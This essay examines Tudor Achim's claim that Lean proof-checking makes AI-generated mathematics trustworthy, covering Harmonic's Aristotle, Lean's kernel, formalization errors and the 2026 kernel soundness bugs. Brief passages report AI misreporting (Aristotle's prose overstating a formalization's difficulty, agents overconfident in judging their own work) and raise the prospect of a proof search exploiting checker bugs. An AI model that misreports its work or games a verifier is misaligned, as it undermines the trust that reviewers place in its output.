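# Tudor Achim's argument that Lean verification makes AI reasoning trustworthy

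## Tudor Achim, Harmonic and how Lean checks a proof

Tudor Achim, the chief executive of the AI company Harmonic, argues that people can rely on an AI's reasoning without trusting the AI, as long as the AI writes the reasoning in a formal language and a separate program checks every step. The AI can make any number of mistakes, because a wrong step fails the check.

Achim chose Lean as both the language and the checker. Lean is an open-source programming language and a proof assistant, meaning a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, searches for proofs and has Lean check them. Achim sells what his argument recommends, so he has a commercial interest in it. Harmonic makes the same case to buyers on its product page, *Aristotle*, which says that Lean checks each step, "so a result never rests on the AI being right".

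### Achim and Harmonic

Achim studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and was later a doctoral candidate at Stanford, according to his biography in *The future of formal mathematics is here* (2025), a notice from SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, for a talk he gave there. He worked at Quora, the question-and-answer site, and co-founded the self-driving software company Helm.ai, where he was chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded Harmonic with Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the trading app Robinhood, who had left a mathematics doctorate after a year. Hammer, an investor, writes in *Solving the AI Reasoning Gap* that both men were already fascinated by the idea of using AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem when they met. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

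Achim runs Harmonic. Tenev is executive chairman, a non-operating role according to OODA Loop's *Robinhood CEO's AI Math Startup Valued at Nearly $900 Million*. The two usually give interviews together, but their claims differ enough that it matters who said what. In a June 2024 press release, the company promised a system that "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations". Hallucinations are false or invented statements that a model presents as true. Tenev repeated the promise in his quoted remarks, while Achim talked about industries where safety is paramount and about giving students and researchers early access.

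Achim makes his case across several appearances. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…*, he explained how Lean represents a theorem. Sequoia led Harmonic's first large funding round that September. He gave the fullest version of the argument in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a February 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. TED released his talk for a general audience, *The path to mathematical superintelligence*, in July 2026, and an interview with DataCamp, which teaches data skills online, followed in August.

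Achim told Sequoia Capital that he had discussed AI theorem proving with a friend as early as 2015, eight years before Harmonic started. At the time, no AI system was good at proposing the next line of a proof, which can be almost anything, whereas a game like Go offers a limited set of moves. Language models changed that, and Lean also matured, with the official release of its current version, Lean 4, in September 2023. Investors have since invested heavily in the combination. Harmonic's November 2025 round valued it at $1.45 billion, and the company still had fewer than 30 employees when Nvidia invested in January 2026, as Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) reported.

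### The chess comparison

Labenz asked whether chess might help explain Lean to people who have never seen it, and Achim used the analogy. In the analogy, a theorem is a claim that the pieces can get from one position to another, and its proof is a list of moves. Lean's kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects each proof, checks every move in order. Achim phrased the check as "does this rule exist in my rule book?" If every move is legal and the last one produces the claimed position, the theorem is proved.

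Lean's kernel checks a proof much as a referee checks a chess game for illegal moves. The referee doesn't need to play well to catch one, whether the player is a grandmaster, a beginner or a cheat. Finding a proof is the hard part, and the kernel gives little help with that. Achim told Sequoia Capital that Lean shows whether an answer is correct, but not whether a failed attempt came close.

### Theorems as types, proofs as programs

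Lean's rules form a system of types. Most programming languages have types in some form. A type specifies what kind of data something is, such as a number or text, and a language that enforces types won't run a program that takes the square root of text.

In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is a piece of data belonging to that type. Adam Mickiewicz University's *A general introduction to type theory* credits the idea to Church, Curry, Howard and de Bruijn and summarizes it as "a proof is a term, a theorem is its type", where a term is any expression in the language. Lean checks a proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the theorem.

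*Notes on Lean*, from the University of Helsinki, describes how each piece of logic corresponds to a type. "A implies B" is the type of functions that take a proof of A and return a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. Falsehood is a type with no members, so nobody should be able to build a term of that type. Lean also has *dependent* types, which can mention particular values. These let Lean express statements such as "for every number n, n + 0 = n". A proof of that statement is a function that takes any n and returns a proof that n + 0 = n.

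Achim described a whole theorem to Sequoia Capital in the same way, with the assumptions as the inputs of a function and the conclusion as its output. If someone writes such a function and Lean accepts it, the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

The example he gave Labenz is about as small as a proof can be. Suppose A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. Then C is true. In Lean:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop)
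    (ha : A) (hab : A → B) (hbc : B → C) : C :=
  hbc (hab ha)
```

Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement, the theorem as written in Lean. `Prop` is the type of statements, so the first line introduces three unspecified statements, A, B and C. The second line names the assumptions: `ha` is a proof of A, `hab` turns a proof of A into a proof of B, and `hbc` turns a proof of B into a proof of C. The conclusion is C, the type after the last colon.

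The proof is the final line, and the kernel works through it from the inside out:

1. `hab` needs a proof of A. `ha` has type A, so the two fit, and `hab ha` has type B.
2. `hbc` needs a proof of B. `hab ha` has type B, so `hbc (hab ha)` has type C.
3. The theorem promised C. The types match and the kernel accepts.

Gawley (2026), in *Curry Howard Correspondence*, works through the same theorem with different names for the assumptions.

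If the last line is changed to `hbc ha`, Lean stops with an error, because the function `hbc` needs a proof of B and `ha` is a proof of A. In practice the part of Lean that reads the typed text reports the mismatch before the kernel checks the term, but the kernel would reject it for the same reason. For example, suppose A is "n is divisible by 4", B is "n is even" and C is "n² is even". The faulty proof supplies a proof that n is divisible by 4 where the next step needs a proof that n is even. C does follow from the assumptions, but Lean rejects the proof because the step from A to B is missing. A human reader would probably fill the gap without noticing it.

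Lean checks only that C follows from the three assumptions. It doesn't check whether A is true, and the theorem remains correct even if one of the assumptions is false.

People rarely write long proofs as bare terms like this one. They use tactics, which are small programs that construct the term, and the kernel then checks the finished term. An AI's proof goes through the same process. The kernel compares the term with a given type, and Achim's argument relies on the fact that the result does not depend on whether a professor, a tactic or a language model produced the term.

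The kernel's small size also helps, since it is the only component a user has to trust. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recommends exporting important proofs and running them through several independently written checkers, reasoning that a fault in one is unlikely to be in the others. AI models found a burst of such faults in 2026. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, says a determined amateur could write another checker, though it would take more than an afternoon.

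### What Lean assumes

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, on which other proofs rest. Lean's underlying logic, a version of a system called the Calculus of Constructions, already contains the rules used above, and the little theorem about A, B and C needs no axioms beyond it. Most serious mathematics in Lean also uses some or all of three standard ones:

```
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
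Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

*Propositional extensionality* is the axiom that two statements are equal if each implies the other. For example, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" imply each other, so a proof can replace either one with the other anywhere.

The axiom of *quotient soundness* lets mathematicians treat different descriptions as one object. For example, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, builds the real numbers out of sequences of fractions. The sequences 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... and 1, 1, 1, ... both approach 1, and the axiom lets Lean prove that they represent the same number. Lean Forward, a set of course notes, lists the whole numbers and the reals among the many types that mathematicians can construct this way.

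*Choice* lets Lean supply a member of any type that has at least one. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that this is "not saying anything controversial" because it only means one can pick an element from a non-empty set. This understates the axiom. In Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard points out that Lean's version can be read as picking a member of *every* non-empty type at once, which is stronger than the usual axiom of choice. It also gives no recipe for finding that member. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* says the principle "magically produces" data from a statement that some exists. Mathematicians argued about choice for decades in the twentieth century for roughly this reason. Nearly all of them use it today, so Achim is right that his audience already accepts the assumptions, though calling them "common sense" is generous.

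Readers can also check a proof's assumptions with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any extra ones its author added. The Lean reference manual runs the command on a small program for finding odd numbers, and the output is the three names above.

Achim then said that all of mathematics, computer science, physics, economics and biology can be built from these axioms. Lean's tutorial makes a narrower claim, that the logic can prove "almost any conventional mathematical theorem". The narrower claim is safer, because a model of an economy written in Lean needs premises about how people behave, and these can't be derived from the axioms.

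### Mathlib and autoformalization

Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have already written in Lean. A new proof can cite any of them instead of starting from axioms. Tenev extends the chess comparison by treating each Mathlib theorem as an extra, more powerful move. When Labenz asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it cited the existing Mathlib theorem for that equation.

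Recall's *The Path to Mathematical Superintelligence* (2026), an automated summary of the TED talk, puts Mathlib at about two million lines of code, covering much of undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Achim likes to describe it as every mathematics textbook in the world merged into one, which is what he expects it to become. Tenev noted in 2024 that it had very little geometry. Human experts review what goes into the library, and Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), treats their review as the reason to trust it. A person has to check that the definition of "prime" is right, for example, because the kernel can confirm only that a proof using that definition is valid.

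Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, and translating it into Lean by hand is slow. Using AI to translate it is called autoformalization. In 2024 Tenev told Sequoia Capital that this was not yet reliable. By February 2026 Achim was describing users who uploaded the full text of a paper, ran Aristotle on it a few times and got a formal version back. He said that a few years earlier, anyone proposing this for a number theory paper would have been "laughed out of any room of mathematicians". Tenev said in the 2024 interview that one risk of translation is that an AI can prove a theorem that differs slightly from the one its user had in mind. He added that the guarantee also assumes a kernel without bugs.

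### Leibniz's plan

Achim traces the scheme to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. When Sequoia Capital asked whom he admired, he named Leibniz for a plan from the late 1600s called the "universal characteristic". He says the plan had a language for exact deduction, an automatic procedure for reasoning in that language, and an encyclopedia of established results. Leibniz hoped that people would then settle their disputes by calculation. According to Recall's summary of the TED talk, Achim presents Lean as the language and Mathlib as the encyclopedia.

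Those two match well, at least for mathematics, though Leibniz wanted the encyclopedia to hold human thought in general. The reasoning procedure matches less closely. Leibniz imagined a single mechanical method that would produce new truths and always be right, whereas Harmonic uses an AI to propose steps, many of them wrong, and a kernel to reject the wrong ones.

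## Why Achim rejects unchecked answers and accepts checked ones

Achim traces Harmonic to a thought experiment from 2023. Language models could then do high school mathematics, poorly, and a year earlier they had done elementary school mathematics poorly. The founders asked themselves what would happen in ten years if someone told a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that any model would make an attempt and produce 100,000 pages, which "you might as well throw in the trash". The pages would probably contain a mistake somewhere, and nobody could follow the argument anyway. (Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI in November 2026, seven years ahead of that schedule. It came in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct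 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.)

His case for Lean has three premises:

1. A long proof in ordinary language probably contains a mistake.
2. There are too few human experts to find the mistakes.
3. Lean's verdict on a proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

If Achim's claims hold, a reader should set aside a long unchecked proof and accept one that Lean has checked, even when the same model wrote both.

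### Errors in long proofs

Informal reasoning is reasoning in ordinary language that no proof assistant has checked, including a model's written chain of thought. Small error rates add up quickly in informal reasoning. Suppose each step of a proof independently has a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that 1,000 steps are all right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000. If Achim's 100,000 pages held ten steps each, the model would need to average no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of a flawless proof.

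These numbers are made up, and real errors aren't independent. One misread definition will cause errors in many steps, and a model that rereads its work will catch some slips. Many mistakes can also be repaired. According to Recall's automated summary of his TED talk, Achim describes how reviewers found a flaw in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles and Richard Taylor then fixed. So a mistake in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, but nobody can rely on the proof until someone finds and fixes the mistake.

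Google DeepMind used a Gemini system to work on hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepMind's finding that of 200 candidate solutions it marked as correct or incorrect, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". This isn't a general error rate for AI proofs, because Erdős problems are much harder than most of what people ask a model, and models have improved since. "Meaningfully correct" also seems to be stricter than validity, since a proof can be free of errors and still answer a trivial reading of the question, and Lean would accept that proof. Still, relying on a randomly chosen solution from the 200 would very likely have been a mistake.

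Papers by human mathematicians have gaps too. LeanMarathon, a team of AI agents that translates whole research papers into Lean, found one in a test paper on a problem that Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. The paper picks an index R where a sequence peaks, in a technical sense, and then uses the bound a_n ≥ eⁿ for a block of indices that includes R. The definition of a peak guarantees the bound at R + 1 but not at R, where the case under discussion explicitly allows it to fail. One agent flagged the step and another repaired it by adjusting an earlier lemma, so the theorem still held. A human reader could easily have missed the gap, because the bound does hold at the next index.

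### The shortage of reviewers

According to Recall's summary of the TED talk, Achim estimated that a model needs four hours to produce a purported solution and an expert needs up to an hour to check it. He put the number of qualified mathematicians at a few thousand, all with other work to do. At those rates, one expert could keep up with four copies of the model, but it is easy to run more copies. If 3,000 mathematicians each set aside an hour a day for checking, 500 copies running around the clock would use up all of that time.

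Tenev worries more about length. He told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody will read a 5,000-page proof, and that the time needed to validate a proof shouldn't grow linearly with its complexity. Lean doesn't quite achieve this, because its kernel has more to check when a proof is longer. But a computer does the extra work, and a person can concentrate on the formal statement, which may be short even when the proof is enormous.

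The mathematician Terence Tao also thinks the bottleneck in science is shifting from generating ideas to verifying them, according to the summary of his March interview with Dwarkesh Podcast (2026). The summary puts the success rate of AI tools at about 1–2% on individual problems. Unless a tool can separate its failures from its successes, reviewers will spend nearly all their time on failures.

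Having another AI read the proofs would mean trusting that AI, and Achim wants to remove the need for such trust. The AI Report, a newsletter, paraphrases him as saying that AI should never grade its own homework. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that agents were overconfident when judging their own output, so no LeanMarathon agent judges its own work. They still use a separate AI reviewer to compare each target theorem's formal statement with the paper's.

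### A verdict that ignores the author

Mathematicians have long used reputation to decide which proofs to believe, and Achim said they relied on their social networks to learn who tends not to make mistakes. He expects Lean to make mathematics more like open-source software, where a stranger can submit a change and the project can test it automatically. The abstract of Metacast's *Formalizing the Future*, a lecture by Lean's creator Leo de Moura, similarly states that Lean removes the reliance on "trust-based verification".

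LeanMarathon already works this way. Its agents submit proofs to a shared repository, which accepts only those that pass an automatic check built around Lean, so nobody needs to know in advance which agents are reliable. During the run on the Erdős–Graham paper, the system launched 58 agents to prove individual lemmas and theorems, and 44 of them had a proof accepted.

The kernel also doesn't check whether a formal statement is well chosen. For example, Mathlib assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum of real numbers that doesn't converge. One LeanMarathon agent wrote a theorem putting an upper bound on such a sum, and the bound held even for a divergent series because 0 is below it. The agents later added the missing assumption that the series converges. Lean would have accepted a proof of the faulty version from anyone. The third premise is therefore true of proofs, but someone still has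 to read the theorem statement.

### Hallucination as exploration

Achim is happy for the model to make mistakes because a checker will remove them. He told The Cognitive Revolution that hallucinations are "a key part of a reasoning system", because they let a model try things that no human has written down. Aristotle tries many approaches that fail, and after enough attempts one works. Achim added that "this whole notion of seeking fundamentally hallucination-free LLMs doesn't really make much sense".

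Achim's company, Harmonic, launched Aristotle in July 2025 as "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". The description of the podcast episode *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence* (Summation with Auren Hoffman, March 2026) still says that the model "eliminates hallucinations". TED's blurb for Achim's talk describes a framework in which "errors are simply impossible".

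Achim's account and the slogan are compatible only if "hallucination-free" refers to the finished Lean proofs and not to the model that writes them. Even then, the slogan doesn't cover the many comments that Achim says Aristotle includes to explain what its Lean code is doing. The comments are in ordinary language and Lean ignores them, so a false comment can accompany a valid proof.

### How Aristotle filters its own guesses

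Aristotle starts from Lean code in which some proofs are missing. A language model takes a goal as input and proposes a tactic, then Lean runs the tactic and returns the remaining goals to the model. The same model also estimates how promising each position is. Harmonic's 2025 technical report describes this as a form of Monte Carlo graph search, which builds on the method DeepMind's AlphaZero used for board games.

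A tactic can split one goal into several, such as one for even numbers and one for odd numbers. One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but a tactic succeeds only if every goal it creates is proved. The search therefore picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest of the resulting goals, so that a hopeless tactic fails early. It also tries to disprove goals, and can abandon any that it disproves.

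For harder theorems, Aristotle adds a planning stage in ordinary language:

1. The model writes an informal proof.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas, which are smaller results on the way to the theorem.
3. It translates the lemmas' statements into Lean and corrects any that produce error messages.
4. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.

If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives the list of lemmas with the proved ones marked. It keeps those and proposes others. Harmonic's report calls the process noisy, with gaps in the informal proofs and errors in the translations. Achim said that the informal system makes "enormous quantities of mistakes". A false lemma wastes computing time, but it can't support the final theorem because the search won't find a valid proof of it. When attempts fail, Harmonic can also retrain the model on them and try again.

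Plane geometry is an exception to the use of Lean. Aristotle sends these problems to Yuclid, a separate solver that applies geometric rules and algebra to a diagram to derive new facts. Harmonic still requires a machine-verified solution, but the argument about Lean's small kernel doesn't automatically apply to Yuclid.

Aristotle earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, by solving five of the six problems. Harmonic counted a problem as solved only if the proof had no gaps and used no unsound axioms. Achim said in February 2026 that the system had changed a lot since the contest, with many of its parts consolidated.

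### Aristotle on research papers

For a longer task, Zhang and colleagues gave Aristotle the text of two 2026 papers, along with the theorems to formalize, and let it run until it stopped. One was the Erdős–Graham paper, and the other included a proof of Erdős Problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Aristotle left gaps in both, each marked with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, while LeanMarathon left none.

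| | Aristotle | LeanMarathon |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Graham paper | 751 lines, 2 gaps, over 40 hours | 8,513 lines, no gaps, about $257 |
| Problem 1196 | 24 lines, 1 gap, over 24 hours | 3,988 lines, no gaps, about $189 |

The comparison is uneven. An earlier version of LeanMarathon spent about twelve days on the same Erdős–Graham paper, restarted roughly eight times and still had 26 gaps. Its designers studied that failure and rebuilt the system, whereas Aristotle got no such tuning. Still, the result counts against the idea that Harmonic's specialized prover has a large lead, because LeanMarathon's agents all ran on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general-purpose model.

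How Aristotle failed matters more for Achim's argument. A phrase like "it follows easily" can conceal a gap in a prose proof, whereas anyone can find a `sorry` with a text search. Nobody was at risk of mistaking Aristotle's incomplete output for a proof.

Aristotle's prose was less dependable than its Lean output. Its report on Problem 1196 cited an earlier formalization of the proof by the company Math Inc. as evidence that the task "typically requires a dedicated team effort". Lean could not check that claim. Math Inc. had in fact used an AI agent, and LeanMarathon then formalized the proof without human help.

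Lean's checks also caught many of LeanMarathon's own mistakes. In its largest run, which covered two further Erdős problems from the second paper, the repair agent diagnosed 32 faulty areas. Six were gaps in the paper's argument. In the other 26, the agents' Lean version had departed from a sound original, so translation into Lean adds errors of its own. Lean exposed some of these errors by refuting false statements, including one that reduced to 1 ≤ 0, but the agents had to find others by comparing the Lean version with the paper.

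### The same score without Lean

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, working in ordinary language. They also missed the sixth problem, which Tenev called about five times harder than the others. DeepMind had used Lean the year before, when its system AlphaProof helped it reach silver-medal level, and then switched to informal reasoning. These results suggest that reliable mathematics doesn't require formal proof.

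Achim replies that the debate between formal and informal is "settled" and that "clearly it's going to be formal". He concedes that some aspects of informal reasoning help, and that people can still argue about the most efficient way to train a model. He is concerned with what happens to the output. An olympiad solution is short enough for a human grader to read carefully, so a high score there is weak evidence about a proof of 5,000 pages. The tie does show that a model can find difficult proofs without Lean, which is consistent with Achim's premises.

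Achim also believes that Lean makes training cheaper because it can quickly grade any number of practice proofs. He says Harmonic was "punching well above our weight" given the resources of its larger rivals. The olympiad scores are consistent with this, but testing it would require knowing what each company spent.

The two approaches have since largely merged. AI models working in ordinary language contributed key ideas to both of LeanMarathon's test papers, and other AI systems then formalized the results. Labenz told Achim that he increasingly saw people draft a proof with GPT-5.2 Pro and then formalize it with Aristotle. Achim is right that Lean gives the stronger guarantee at the end of this process, but the debate isn't settled, since much of the discovery still happens informally.

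Lean also can't practically check some proofs until its library, Mathlib, grows. Zhang and colleagues tried to formalize OpenAI's 2026 disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The disproof depends on advanced number theory, almost none of which was in Mathlib, so LeanMarathon's agents replaced the real object with a dummy one containing placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, which contained no invalid step but proved nothing about the actual problem. The run then stalled because later steps needed the real object. Until somebody adds the missing mathematics to Mathlib, people have to judge a proof like this by reading it.

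### Checking a proof and understanding it

Achim also told The Cognitive Revolution that "there's no more interpretable way to output math than in Lean". A computer can check the proof, and a person who doesn't understand a step can click "go to definition" and keep clicking until everything is clear.

This works well for finding out what a term means or which earlier theorem a step uses. It works less well for finding out why a proof succeeds. Here is a short Lean proof that 2ab is never more than a² + b²:

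```
theorem double_product_le (a b : ℝ) :
    2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The hint in brackets is the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. Multiplying it out gives a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, and moving 2ab to the other side gives the theorem. A student would want to see those two steps, but neither appears in the code. The `nlinarith` tactic searches for the algebra by itself, and clicking on it opens the source code of a search program. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their agents tended strongly to use automated tactics like this one instead of explicit steps.

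Length is another obstacle. One of LeanMarathon's theorems takes about 62 lines of prose to prove in the original paper, but the Lean version needs roughly 84 definitions, lemmas and theorems. A step the paper calls "a routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas. The extra detail helps someone who doubts that step, but it makes the overall idea harder to see. Achim's two reasons for throwing away the 100,000 pages were that they probably contained a mistake and that the argument was impossible to follow. Lean deals with the mistake, but a Lean version of the same proof would probably be even longer.

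Harmonic doesn't train Aristotle mainly for readability. Achim said the company has done "essentially zero" expert comparison of proofs for elegance and aims to reduce the computation that future proofs require. That favors a short proof over a needlessly long one, but a proof that takes a computer little work to find may still be hard for a person to learn from. According to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, the company's phone app displays a solution together with the corresponding Lean code.

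Tao treats verification and human digestion as separate stages of AI-assisted mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues follow him. OpenAI's summary of a discussion between Tao and Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, warns against relying on AI "without understanding or validating its outputs". Lean does much of the validating.

Zhang and colleagues hope Lean will eventually help with understanding too. A Lean proof records every detail, so an AI could translate it into ordinary language at whatever level a reader wants, from a one-page overview to a full derivation. LeanMarathon already stores a prose version of each lemma next to the Lean code. Its automatic check confirms that the prose cites the same lemmas as the formal proof, but can't confirm that the explanation is right.

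## What people must still judge after Lean accepts a proof

Achim and Tenev each attach a condition to the claim that Lean-checked output needs no trust. Achim says the formal statement must be right, and Tenev says the kernel must have no bug. Both conditions have failed in documented cases since late 2025.

### Errors in the formal statement

Buzzard's Xena post of November 2026 sets out tests for AI-written Lean code, and its first example is a faulty statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code defines the theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers, but `ℕ`, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean version is false. It still compiles, because the code only defines a claim and doesn't try to prove it. Requiring a, b and c to be positive would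 fix it.

A formalization error that makes the statement false does limited damage, because every attempt to prove it fails and somebody eventually asks why. A system that also tries to disprove its goals, as Aristotle does, might return a valid disproof of a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The opposite error is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. If a theorem's assumptions can't all hold, any conclusion follows from them:

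```
theorem anything (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 1 = 2 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

Here `h` is a proof that n is below 0, and `Nat.not_lt_zero` is Lean's own proof that no natural number is below 0. From these two contradictory proofs, `absurd` can produce a proof of any statement, here 1 = 2. Lean is right to accept this because no natural number satisfies the theorem's assumption. The command `#print axioms` wouldn't expose the problem either, because the impossible assumption is part of the theorem's statement, not an axiom.

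*Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Lau, 2026) includes a harmless example of contradictory assumptions. Lau gave Aristotle a 2009 olympiad problem about a grasshopper that makes n jumps and must avoid a set of forbidden points. Aristotle's formal statement assumes that the set has fewer than n members, but it also allows n = 0. No set has fewer than 0 members, so the theorem is vacuously true in that case, though it keeps its meaning in all the others. In a research theorem with a dozen technical assumptions, a contradiction could cover every case and be much harder to spot.

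### When the Lean code and the paper differ

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that 290 theorems came with code, and that in around 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem.

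OpenAI's authors have since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Achim would predict this, but it is weak evidence for his argument. About 60% of the papers had no Lean code, so even if Lean made no difference, there would be about a one in five chance that all three retracted papers lacked it.

Even when Lean confirms the main theorem, the written proof can be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is valid but is not the argument they had supplied.

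Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker, and it reaches the bound through a different infinite sum. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. This doesn't contradict Achim's claim, which concerns the Lean proof, but most mathematicians will learn the argument from the paper.

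### Erdős problem 124

At the end of November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers. Nguyễn shared the news on the Lean community's chat site in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Buzzard first responded by asking for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy".

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied about two and a half hours later that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two problem collections from 1997. But Erdős had also asked a harder version in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on that one. Bloom rated the solved version at the level of a mathematics competition and doubted that many people had seriously thought about it. He speculated that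 Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao agreeing that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis from the problem. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the problem and the system found a solution within hours.

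Aristotle solved an easier version of the problem than Erdős probably intended. Alexeev believed the Lean statement faithfully represented the problem on Bloom's website, and comparing the two wouldn't have revealed the omission, because finding it required knowing where the problem came from.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file had no gaps marked `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But the disproof was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of falsehood, from which any theorem follows.

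The cause was a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura traced it to the way the kernel handled nested inductive types. Programmers define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if its members can sit inside another type, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a type by building a simpler auxiliary one. That step dropped some parameters, so the kernel never checked them. An attacker could therefore supply a term of the wrong type for one of these parameters and derive a contradiction.

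De Moura calls this a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The Lean team pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and then tightened the kernel's checks on such parameters. An ordinary proof was very unlikely to trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads typed text catches the bad term. Kumar's file bypassed that check by sending the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura reports no genuine theorem that depended on the bug.

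The file also exploited a different bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so the file passed only an out-of-date copy. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both programs current.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He also objects to how much Lean's kernel contains. Isabelle derives inductive types from a few basic axioms, outside its kernel, where a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. (He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well.)

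Two days later de Moura had a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe a later bogus proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted.

These bugs complicate Achim's premise that Lean's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. A mathematician's honest mistakes will almost never trigger an obscure kernel bug, but a system that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept might find one. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless asked, and he called the worry theoretical. But AI models can clearly find such bugs when asked.

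Bugs outside Lean's kernel can also mislead a user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a function that cuts up strings of text, which made Lean 4.33.1 display the checkmarks of a finished proof beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the developers fixed the function in the next version.

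### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner responded to the bugs with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision, as de Moura reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and its terms as their members. Falsehood, the type with no members, becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of falsehood, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which is impossible. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July and addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be contradictory.

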